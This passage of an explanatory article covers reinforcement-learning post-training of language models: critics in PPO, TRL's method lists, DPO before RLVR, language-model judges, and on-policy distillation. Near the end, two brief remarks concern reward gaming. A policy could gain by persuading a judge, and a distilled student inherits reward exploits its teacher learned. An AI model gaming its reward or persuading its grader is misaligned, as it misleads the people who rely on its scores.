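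These results may not generalize to other settings. Each terminal result comes from one training run, and the reported errors cover only repeated testing of the finished model. PPO led in all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes, so its lead is probably not due to luck, though the exact margin could be. Wei and colleagues also used a fixed number of updates and tried only one starting model for each kind of task. The critics received worked solutions in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks, all of which were hidden from the policy. In mathematics, a critic without this information gave nearly the same accuracy, but nobody ran that check on the terminal tasks.

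The study still reconciles results that seemed to conflict. Hou and colleagues found a critic useful on long tasks with 128 attempts per batch, and Wei and colleagues also found an advantage under those conditions. A critic helps less with shorter answers and large batches, so an engineer can reasonably leave it out. The case for a critic is stronger when attempts are expensive, because a team that pays for sandboxes and tool calls has more reason to learn as much as it can from each attempt.

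### What one software library kept

*TRL v1.0* (March 2026) recounts the history of TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source library for post-training. It describes three successive designs, shaped by PPO, DPO and GRPO. The reward model seemed permanent in the first, became optional in the second and was often replaced by a verifier in the third. The developers concluded that code built around the reward model's original form would have become obsolete twice.

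Library developers responded by sharing less code between methods. TRL's RLOO and GRPO programs, for example, are almost the same line for line, so that developers can change one without breaking the other. The duplication also fits the algebra, which showed how similar the two methods are.

Version 1.0 divided the training programs into a stable set, which users can rely on not to change abruptly, and an experimental set, which comes with no such promise. The division changed within months. The table compares the list of methods from soon after that release with the list in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation at about version 1.11:

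| Method | After version 1.0 | About version 1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO, GRPO, RLOO | Stable | Stable |
| Reward model training | Stable | Stable |
| KTO | Experimental | Stable |
| General distillation program | Not listed | Stable |
| PPO | Experimental | Experimental |
| Online DPO | Experimental | Experimental |
| ORPO, CPO | Experimental | Experimental |

The list is consistent with the usual history, in which PPO fell out of favor and DPO and GRPO came into general use. DPO has also outlasted several losses meant to replace it. But a method's status doesn't depend only on demand. Hugging Face promotes a method when it has enough users to justify the work of maintaining it, so a popular method with awkward code can wait while one that is easier to maintain moves up. For example, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation called KTO's return to the stable set a high priority, but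 the developers planned to rewrite it first to match the other trainers.

Use is also hard to observe. People download TRL about 3 million times a month, but a download doesn't show which method someone ran, or whether they trained a model. Hugging Face acknowledges that most deployments are private. Large laboratories often have their own software or use systems built for bigger models. One such system, veRL, had about a thirtieth of TRL's downloads but could train a 671-billion-parameter model, and it supported PPO. TRL's list is better evidence of what small teams can conveniently run than of what trained the largest models. PPO's experimental label there doesn't show that critics were obsolete, and Z.ai went back to using one that same year.

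### DPO as a middle stage

DPO stayed in use partly because engineers began using it before reinforcement learning instead of choosing between the two. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The Allen Institute for AI kept that order for the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025) but replaced PPO with a revised form of GRPO in the last stage.

The pairs for DPO can be easy to make. Olmo 3 paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from its 0.6-billion-parameter version, and treated the larger model's answer as preferred. More SFT on the larger model's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, while DPO on the pairs made it better. Tunstall and colleagues had seen the same contrast with Zephyr two years earlier. Apparently, a model that has little more to gain from imitating good answers can still learn from how they differ from bad ones.

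DPO on such pairs takes little compute and improves a model before reinforcement learning, which takes much more. The stage is optional, since DeepSeek-R1 was trained without it.

### Grading what a program can't check

Learned rewards also remained in use after DeepSeek-R1. Olmo 3 used a language model to grade general chat, and programs to check mathematics and code.

Hou and colleagues combined a judge of this kind with a critic. The policy had to write in one of several styles, and the judge, GLM-4.7, gave a reward of 1 only if the text was both good and in the currently preferred style. During training, the researchers changed the preferred style from cute to "chuunibyou" (the manner of a self-dramatizing teenager), and then to classical. The policy adapted to each change, and it did so faster with a critic than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards.

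Suppose 90% of answers earned the reward before a change and 10% do afterwards. That average lags behind the change, so it is still close to 0.9 at first. A rare answer in the new style then gets an advantage of only 0.1, instead of the 0.9 it would get with an accurate baseline. The experiment used a simple, artificial preference, but it shows a use for a critic unrelated to long reasoning.

Companies have also begun to automate reward creation. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai built pipelines to generate reward signals for GLM-5.3, and that a "judge agent" confirmed each generated programming exercise was solvable before the model trained on it. Using a language model to check exercises in advance is safer than using it to grade the policy's answers, because the policy gets no reward for persuading the judge.

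### Merging specialists by distillation

A different combination of old methods spread in 2026. Developers train separate specialist models, for example in mathematics, programming and agent tasks, and then transfer their skills to one model. Xiaomi did this for MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek did it for DeepSeek V4, training its specialists with SFT and GRPO.

The merging step is called on-policy distillation. Ordinary distillation is a form of SFT in which a student model imitates answers that a teacher model has written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher only reports how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. In its simplest form, each token gets a reward of

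log(π_teacher/π_student)

If the student chose a token with a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.39, so the token becomes less likely. A token with a probability of 0.2 under the student and 0.6 under the teacher gets +1.10. Averaged over the student's own answers, the sum of these rewards is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. This is the same as PPO's penalty for drift with β set to 1, the teacher as the reference model, and no other reward. Engineers now use this penalty, which once limited how far a policy moved, to train the policy toward a better model.

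The method combines advantages of different algorithms. The student trains on its own fresh answers, as in PPO and GRPO, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. Each token gets its own signal, which GRPO can't provide and PPO can provide only with a critic. If an answer begins well and goes wrong in the middle, the teacher's probabilities can show where. The method needs no verifier, so the same procedure works for a proof, a program or a letter.

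Hugging Face's *TRL* page for version 1.11 describes a variant that compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the one the student generated. This gives a steadier signal but takes more memory, so the program processes the answer in portions. The variant uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with a mixture of the two. Unlike the log ratio, this measure can't become extremely large when the teacher gives a token a probability near zero.

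Agarwal and others described on-policy distillation for language models in 2023, and it became more useful once RLVR could produce specialist models worth copying. Training the specialists separately lets each team choose its own answer length, group size and rewards, and avoids a single run in which progress on one task damages performance on another. This approach requires several training runs instead of one, and enough computation for the teachers to score the student's answers.

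Distillation also can't replace the methods used to train the teachers. It moves the student toward what a teacher already does, so the training signal fades as the two become alike, and the student picks up any reward exploits the teacher learned. To get a better specialist, engineers still have to choose prompts, build verifiers and decide whether a critic is worth the extra memory and compute.
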